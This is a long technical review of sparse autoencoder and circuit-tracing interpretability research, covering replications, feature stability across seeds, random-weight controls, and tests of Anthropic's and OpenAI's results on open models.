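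Cunningham and Smith then worked with Sharkey, who supervised the next project. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained dictionaries mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each training run took under an hour on one graphics card.

The features were scored automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature based on five passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages, half of which strongly activated it and half of which were chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

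In a comparison of 150 features per method, the dictionary features scored far higher than random directions, single dimensions of the residual stream, or directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Outscoring these alternatives is a modest standard, and some dictionary features still scored low. The first five in one dictionary, which are in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

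Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. They ran the 410-million-parameter model on pairs of IOI sentences with different indirect objects, and copied feature activations from one run (the target) into the other. Copying a fairly small number of dictionary features moved the predictions closer to the target's than copying the same number of directions from principal component analysis. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

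However, the dictionaries lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47 (perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$). The method worked less well on MLP layers. Many of the features there were more interpretable than neurons, but when the dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to score.

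### Anthropic's one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, a few weeks after the Pythia paper. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' activations and focused on one with 4,096.

"Towards Monosemanticity" mainly claims that its features are much more specific than neurons. It examines four in detail, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing data as text). Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron was equivalent to it.

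Bricken and colleagues had picked these four because they were easy to check, so they also scored a random sample. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores, out of 14, reflected how confident and specific the interpretation was, and whether it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The strongest activations alone can make a muddled neuron seem clear, so Jermyn rated each range of activation separately. The sample had 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

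Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the MLP the dictionary captures by calculating the share of the loss recovered, much as Redwood Research had done for induction heads. The share is 0% if the reconstruction is no better than setting the MLP's activations to zero, and 100% if it works as well as the real activations. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

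They also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The only intelligible features in that dictionary responded to single tokens, which suggests that the richer ones come from what the model has learned. This control matters because dictionaries from transformers with random weights can get automated interpretability scores close to those from trained models. Without such a comparison, a high automated score is weak evidence that a feature is part of the model's computation.

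The Anthropic and Pythia studies differ in nearly every detail:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, with 6 or 24 layers | One-layer transformer |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Autoencoder's training data | 5–50 million vectors | 8 billion vectors |
| Encoder and decoder | Shared weights | Separate weights |
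| Dead features | No resampling | Resampled four times |
| Judges of interpretability | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | A blinded author, and Claude |

The two teams worked at the same time and both built on Conjecture's report, so neither study replicates the other. But both found interpretable features using different models, layer types and training recipes, which shows that such features don't depend on any one of these choices. Those differences also make the studies' numbers impossible to compare.

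### Nanda's replication

The best-known outside replication is Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). It is not strictly independent, because Nanda had worked on the 2022 induction-head paper, had seen Anthropic's preliminary results, and had received advice on training from its researchers. They also published a summary of the replication with their own paper.

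Nanda used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and a smoother activation function called GELU instead of ReLU. The dictionary had 16,384 features, eight per neuron, as in the original. Training used 2 billion tokens and took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

The reconstruction recovered 92% of the loss, compared with 79% in the original, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and settings differ. The 92% also depends on the baseline. Replacing every neuron with its average activation, which carries no information about the text, recovered 25%. Measured from that baseline, the autoencoder recovered (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 89%.

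About 60% of the features almost never activated. Nanda looked at the first eight of the rest and found that six seemed interpretable. One responds to headlines, where words start with capitals. Another responds to phrases such as "and I" and makes "'ll" more likely as the next token. Nanda acknowledges that this was not a rigorous study of interpretability.

In the replication, Nanda tested more systematically whether features are just neurons. For each ordinary feature, he squared the decoder weights and calculated how much of the total came from the largest few. A single neuron dominated about 4% of features, and a group of two to ten neurons dominated another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. This supports Anthropic's claim that looking at neurons one at a time would miss most features.

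Nanda also reports a bug in the code, which was supposed to keep every feature's direction at length 1. At each step, the code removed the part of the update that pointed along the direction, but it never reset the length, and even a step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer. The lengths therefore drifted, so the autoencoder could partly avoid the sparsity penalty. Nanda warns that this may have affected the other results.

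### Why did most of the features hardly ever activate?

Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar but much smaller cluster of rare features. In their main dictionary, 4% of features were dead and 7% had "ultralow density". Nanda's figure was 60%, partly because he counted features active on fewer than one token in 10,000, while Bricken and colleagues' limit was one in a million. By the end of training, most of Nanda's rare features were active on between one token in 32,000 and one in 10,000, so hardly any would have met the stricter limit. Still, they formed a clearly separate group from the ordinary features and took up most of the dictionary, yet removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

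Nanda suspected the resampling method. The replication gave unused features new random weights instead of pointing them at badly reconstructed inputs. Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights and found that they worked worse.

Nearly all the rare features had almost the same encoder direction, so they tended to activate together, and on one input 95% of them did. Their decoder directions had little in common. When Nanda trained a second autoencoder on the same language model with a different seed, the shared encoder direction was almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflects something real in the language model, but Bricken and colleagues thought the rare features were an artefact of training the autoencoder.

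A commenter on Nanda's post suggested an explanation that fits both observations. The sparsity penalty pushes useless features towards never activating. If a useless feature has encoder direction $w$ and offset $b$, the penalty favours the direction that gives the least activation on average over the data:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\right].$$

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations are solving the same problem, so they can learn the same direction from different seeds. That direction depends on the language model, but it doesn't represent anything the model uses. This would also explain why Nanda couldn't find a meaning for it. When Nanda prevented the features from using that direction, they clustered around a new one, as expected if several directions are nearly as good for keeping features inactive.

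Nanda found the argument persuasive, but it doesn't fit all the observations. The commenter expected the features to become steadily rarer, whereas Nanda had seen them become more common after about 1.6 billion tokens. Nanda's rare features also lacked the large negative offsets that Anthropic's had. Nanda later trained autoencoders on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model and got truly dead features but few rare ones. The cluster therefore looks more like a product of the training set-up than a general property of language models, though its exact cause is unclear.

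### A closer copy, and a less successful one

A 2024 reimplementation by the GitHub user shehper stayed much closer to the original. It has the same number of neurons and features and follows Anthropic's resampling scheme, but it uses a different web text dataset and trains the autoencoder on about half as much data.

| | Bricken and colleagues | shehper | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
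| Features | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activation vectors used | 8 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| Dead features | 4% | 7% | None found |
| Very rare features | 7% | About 5% | About 60% |

Dead and very rare features make up about 11–12% of the dictionary in both the original and the close copy, which supports the idea that the 60% came from Nanda's training choices. The copy also has features for Hebrew, Japanese, French, sports leagues and mathematical typesetting, which anyone can browse on a public page. It doesn't report what share of its features are interpretable, so it confirms that such features exist but not how common they are.

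The original paper defines the loss inconsistently. Its formula sums the squared errors over all 512 neurons, but the text below the formula describes the error as an average over them. The penalty is a sum either way, so using the formula with the published values of $\lambda$ would make the penalty 512 times too weak relative to the error. The close copy's training code uses the average.

Not everyone who tried was satisfied with the features. One person who set out to replicate the paper began by blaming every uninterpretable feature on a bug, poor settings or the method itself, but later worked out another possible reason. In a one-layer model, a feature in the MLP adds to the logits in fixed proportions. If a feature has activation $a$ and adds $a\,l_1$ and $a\,l_2$ to the logits of two tokens, then, with everything else held fixed,

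$$\frac{P(\text{token 2})}{P(\text{token 1})} \propto e^{a(l_2 - l_1)}.$$

As $a$ grows, this ratio can only rise or only fall. But in weather reports that describe days as "pleasant" or "unpleasant", "pleasant" might become more likely and then less likely as the temperature rises. No single feature that tracks temperature can produce this pattern, so the model would have to combine several, and each might look meaningless alone. A correct dictionary could therefore contain features that nobody can label.

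The argument shows only that this could happen, not how often it does. But it makes a disappointing replication hard to interpret, because the replicator can't tell a faulty autoencoder from a faithful one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) explain in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that there is no direct way to measure success without knowing a model's true features. They propose choosing a specific task and comparing the autoencoder with a dictionary built from concepts already known to matter for that task.

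### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Researchers soon moved on to models with more layers. In December 2023, Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller released open dictionaries and software for training more. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported that the method also works on the outputs of attention layers, which neither of the 2023 papers had studied in depth. *How polysemantic can one neuron be* (2024) examines a two-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One neuron was the main component of over 400 features, but the most interpretable of these features mostly did not align with any single neuron, much as Nanda had found.

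The most ambitious of these early releases was Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). According to the model page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, it consists of 12 dictionaries with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens. Bloom kept the separate encoder and decoder weights of Anthropic's design but replaced resampling with "ghost gradients", a method meant to give dead features a learning signal. It replaces their ReLU with an exponential, which is never flat and so always provides a gradient for adjusting the encoder.

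Because the code was public, an outsider was able to notice within a day of the release that it applied the exponential after the ReLU instead of in place of it. For a dead feature, the ReLU returns zero and the exponential of zero is 1. Small changes to the encoder weights don't change that output, so the encoder still received no gradient. Bloom confirmed that ghost gradients had not worked as intended, but found that the dictionaries were still quite good. Readable features and good reconstruction therefore don't show that every part of an implementation works.

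Anyone can browse Bloom's features on Neuronpedia, a website that also lists later GPT-2 small feature dictionaries from other groups, including Apollo Research and OpenAI.

### How many features can people label?

Outsiders have firmly replicated the claim that sparse autoencoders find some interpretable features in small language models. The replications cover one-layer and deeper models, and both MLPs and the residual stream. The evidence that features are more interpretable than neurons is weaker, because Nanda and shehper did not score neurons for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compared the two for MLPs, but their scores were automated.

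No outsider has matched the original's blind scoring, and Nanda's sample of eight is too small to estimate a rate. If six of eight randomly chosen features are interpretable, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 97%. That share also leaves out the rare features, which Nanda could not interpret. If 75% of the ordinary features are interpretable and none of the rare ones are, only about 30% of the whole dictionary is interpretable.

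Getting a better estimate from the public dictionaries would take little work. Raters could judge 100 features and 100 neurons, chosen at random, without knowing which were which. That would estimate the share of each that is interpretable to within about ten percentage points. It would not show that another dictionary trained on the same model contains the same features.

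## Do two dictionaries trained on the same model agree?

If sparse autoencoder features are parts of a language model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find mostly the same features, even from different random seeds. Published estimates of the share of features that two such autoencoders have in common range from 30% to over 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the type of autoencoder, and a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the features are arbitrary.

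### How to match features

Autoencoders learn features in no particular order, so feature 1 in one dictionary has no special relationship to feature 1 in another. Researchers usually match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B contains (0.96, 0.28, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0). Their similarities are:

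| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The simplest rule pairs each feature in A with its nearest neighbour in B and counts a match if their similarity is at least 0.7. All three features then match, but A1 and A2 both match B1. A one-to-one assignment picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. The similarity between A2 and B3 is only 0.60, below the threshold, so the dictionaries share two features out of three.

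Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart, so they can still differ noticeably. But such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in a layer with 768 dimensions almost never have a similarity above 0.2.

### From two models to two seeds

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds. Directions in different models aren't comparable, so they matched each feature in their main dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations on the same text correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, and conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". But they also suggested that some of the weaker matches might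 reflect real differences between the two models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, removed that possibility by using only one model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared by this test, and only 30% were in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,072 features.

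They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in another dictionary, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So some features are far more reproducible than others.

Unmatched features can look sensible. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated description scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72. Someone who looked only at that dictionary would have no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed.

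### The type of autoencoder matters

Both of these dictionaries came from TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries of the ReLU type and found over 90% of features in both seeds. Among TopK autoencoders, agreement fell as the dictionary or $k$ grew and rose with longer training.

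Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table shows some of the types they compared. (JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold that the autoencoder learns for each feature.)

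| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU dictionaries are the most stable, but they reconstruct the activations worse than a TopK dictionary with a similar number of active features. A ReLU dictionary needs almost three times as many active features to get close to the smaller TopK dictionary's reconstruction. Undertraining explains only part of the instability. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

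A poor choice of settings can almost eliminate agreement. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Pythia 70M from three random seeds. With $k = 64$, 64% of features had a match in both other dictionaries, but with $k = 256$ only 3% did. Most features at $k = 256$ hardly ever activated, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

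Matched features seem to be the same in practice. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match in the other dictionary had almost none. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies a vision model, goes further by testing whether ablating either feature in a pair has the same effect on the output. The share of pairs that pass is higher in layer 11 than in layer 6. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside cosine similarity.

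These comparisons probably overstate how well two separate laboratories would agree. All three language-model teams fed every autoencoder the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say likely makes features easier to match. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) came closer to the conditions of separate laboratories by training autoencoders on different collections of text. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across the collections, compared with at most 15% of directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

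### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

A second team may also choose a different dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in their smallest dictionary and three in a dictionary eight times as large, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. They called this feature splitting. If dictionaries of different sizes differed only in this way, small ones would be coarse summaries of large ones.

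In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, both trained on GPT-2 small. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have missed that information altogether. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", but the closest feature in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

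The other complication is that features can combine. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can give each colour and shape its own, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though "blue" and "square" are more basic.

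To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features contain something the labelled parts don't capture. Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both helped to establish sparse autoencoders, co-wrote the paper, which makes its negative conclusion more credible.

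Peng and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They proved that if a model's representations are sparse sums of basic features, under certain conditions a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features, and larger dictionaries recover more. About 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Broad features such as "Food" also tended to remain alongside narrower ones such as "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". A feature for words starting with "a" got worse as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest, so some splitting may come from too strict a limit on active features. Leask and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not study very large dictionaries. The two studies also used different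 kinds of model, so neither directly refutes the other.

### Unstable features in a stable space

Two dictionaries can share no features and still describe the same thing. Suppose one contains the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2).$$

No similarity between them exceeds 0.67, so by the usual rule they have nothing in common. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

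Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the main directions of one dictionary's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another's. However, these features occupied a fairly large space, with an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features.

They also built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. So even when real features exist, autoencoders may reliably find only the space that contains them. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. Hu and colleagues cite the GPT-2 result as a reason to ask whether single features are the right unit of explanation.

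The unstable features have less effect on the model. They activate less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Automated descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%).

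### Training for stability

In a position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to make agreement between runs an explicit goal, and reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders. This is an average similarity, while the 30% and 42% above are shares of features that pass a threshold, so the results don't contradict each other. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80 but only half would count as shared.

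Several teams have since tried to improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many seeds, used those that recurred most to initialize a new dictionary, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which made dictionaries from two seeds consistently more similar in Gemma 2 2B. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tests a penalty on the weights, using the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose.

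Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two autoencoders can describe the same input with different features even when the dictionary is perfectly reproducible. For example, if both dictionaries contain "blue", "square" and "blue square", one autoencoder may describe a blue square with two features and the other with one. In Pythia 160M, where each autoencoder used 40 features per input, two standard TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds shared roughly 23 of them. Allowing negative activations raised this to about 31 but made reconstruction slightly worse. Their best method for reconstruction produced no more agreement between seeds than the standard one.

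Two dictionaries can also agree closely because they had the same starting point in training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which may partly explain the similarities between its dictionaries. *Aligned Training* also attributes the stability of an earlier method, Archetypal SAEs, to a shared starting point.

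### Interpretable features in a random network

Agreement between seeds is hard to measure, but reporting how interpretable the features are instead is not enough, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They scored the features automatically by how well a language model could use a feature's description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted ones.

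In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared scored near chance. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those in trained models, did not become more complex in later layers. A random network still preserves information about which word was in its input, and an autoencoder can detect that information.

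In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at or kept close to random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A replication that reports only such scores therefore shows that the autoencoder found patterns a language model can describe, but not that the original model learned them or that another run would find them. Comparing seeds adds information. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

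### Products of the method, or samples from a larger set?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features a model uses. On this reading, the features are partly products of the method, which explains why agreement depends so heavily on the type of autoencoder, why sparsity can favour a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, and why removing unstable features has so little effect.

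Alternatively, the model may have far more real features than any dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different sample. This would explain why about half of the features in the main GPT-2 experiment recur in nearly every run, and why common features are the most likely to persist as dictionaries grow. It also fits the finding that larger dictionaries agree less, since they would include more of the rare features that are likely to differ between seeds.

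Artificial data suggest that both can be true at once. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 features each. Three types recovered 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. The missing features were real by construction, but most of what those three types learned in their place did not correspond to separate true features.

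To tell the readings apart in a real model, researchers could take features that appear in only one small dictionary and look for them in a much larger one trained from another seed. They should also look for random directions from the same space as those features. If the larger dictionary contains the features much more often than the random directions, the small dictionary had probably sampled something real. If it contains both equally often, the choice of direction was arbitrary.

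Ablation would test whether the model uses the feature as a unit. If it does, removing the Supreme Court feature, for instance, should damage predictions in legal citations more selectively than removing an equally strong random direction from the same space. If both removals do similar damage, the model may use the space without using that direction.

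## Have findings from closed models been reproduced on open ones?

Some of the best-known interpretability results are about Claude and GPT-4, whose weights Anthropic and OpenAI have not released. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on those models, so they can only test whether the same methods give similar results on open ones. Several of these tests have found similar results, which is stronger evidence that the methods work than that the original claims about Claude or GPT-4 are correct.

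### Millions of features

In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) that sparse autoencoders work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

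Many of the features are abstract. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. Others respond to the same concept in several languages, or to both insecure code and discussions of it. Finding features for rarer concepts takes a larger dictionary. Turning features up or down changed Claude's output in ways that fitted the features' labels. Some features concern deception, sycophancy and other safety problems, but Templeton and colleagues caution that a model can have a feature that represents lying even if it doesn't lie.

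Nobody outside Anthropic could closely replicate this experiment, even with a similar model, because the paper omits Claude's size and the units on some plots.

OpenAI's comparable study is easier to check. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the more common measure, the share of the loss recovered. High scores on that measure, including those from the small-model replications, can therefore hide a large loss of information.

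Gao and colleagues ran many of the same experiments on GPT-2 small and released the code and dictionaries. The amount of training text an autoencoder needed grew at similar rates with the number of features $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Outsiders can check only the GPT-2 small figure. Using GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues have already confirmed one of the main claims about the method, that a TopK autoencoder gives better reconstructions than a ReLU autoencoder with as many active features.

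Some of the broader claims have been reproduced on open models more fully than others. Outside researchers have found features in models such as Llama 3 8B that a language model can describe, but this proves little, because Heap and colleagues also found such features in networks with random weights. Intervening on features also works in at least some open models. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, altering features that track where clauses end changes how the model continues an ambiguous sentence. Claims about safety-related features are harder to test on open models. A small model may lack a deception feature because it has learned little about deception, so the absence would not be evidence about Claude.

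### How circuit tracing works

A dictionary shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from one step to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, presents a method for tracing those steps and applies it to an 18-layer language model. A companion paper applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method relies on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse stand-in for a model's MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a CLT predicts what the MLPs will output from what they receive. Each feature reads the input to the MLP in one layer and can write to the output of that MLP and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

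$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{s \le \ell} D_{s\to\ell}\, f_s,$$

where $f_s$ lists the feature activations in layer $s$ and $D_{s\to\ell}$ is the matrix through which they write to layer $\ell$.

Researchers then build an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced the output on one prompt:

1. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They replace the MLPs with the CLT and add an error term wherever its prediction is off, so that the output stays the same.
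3. They freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for this prompt. Each feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from the tokens, earlier features and error terms.
4. They calculate each contribution. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times the weight of its connection to the target. A feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2.
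5. They remove the weak parts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for instance, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit and the connections that account for 95% of the effect along edges.

Because step 3 freezes attention, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". The research group OpenMOSS has since added parts that represent attention, and Neuronpedia can draw such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

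Anthropic used its graphs to support several claims about how Claude works. According to the company's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude picks the rhyming word that will end a line, then writes the line to lead to it. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same name, highlights the finding that Claude uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic's other examples covered multi-step reasoning, addition and how Claude avoids making up answers.

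### Testing the method on a known circuit

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had already studied this task in 2023 and found MLP neurons that work together to suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Since a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the model's MLPs, it should find something similar.

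Goodfire trained its CLT on 100 million tokens. The CLT had 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers (589,824 in total), with 79 active on average. Its token accuracy was 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which GPT-2's top prediction stayed the same when all its MLPs were replaced. Goodfire considers this consistent with Anthropic's results.

The team built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the greatest influence on the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each selected feature raised or lowered the logit of each possible answer.

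The graph led mostly from the "11" in "1711" to the last position, as expected. The most influential features promoted large numbers, as the neurons had. But several details did not match the earlier account:

- The top feature for the answer 18 promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would therefore promote 62 even after 90.
- Other features worked only within a narrow range. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
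- One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Some of the narrowness probably comes from the study's design. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire chose features using one, so a feature that recognises only 11 was unusually likely to be chosen. Goodfire also hand-picked the features it describes and did not ablate them, so the study doesn't establish how much GPT-2 depends on them. The study is good evidence that another team can build a CLT and find relevant features with it, but weaker evidence that the resulting graph describes the mechanism accurately.

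### Which of Anthropic's examples recur?

By August 2025, several groups had reimplemented circuit tracing. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme had released Circuit Tracer, which worked with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B, and EleutherAI had released a separate library, Attribute. Users could also download trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) when Lin (2025) announced a joint review of this work in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. *CLT-Forge* (2026) later added another open library for training CLTs.

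*The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, concludes that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though the graphs had gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret. The review isn't independent, since Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who co-wrote it, had led the original work.

The clearest example is two-step reasoning. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The attribution graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model doesn't rely only on the intermediate step.

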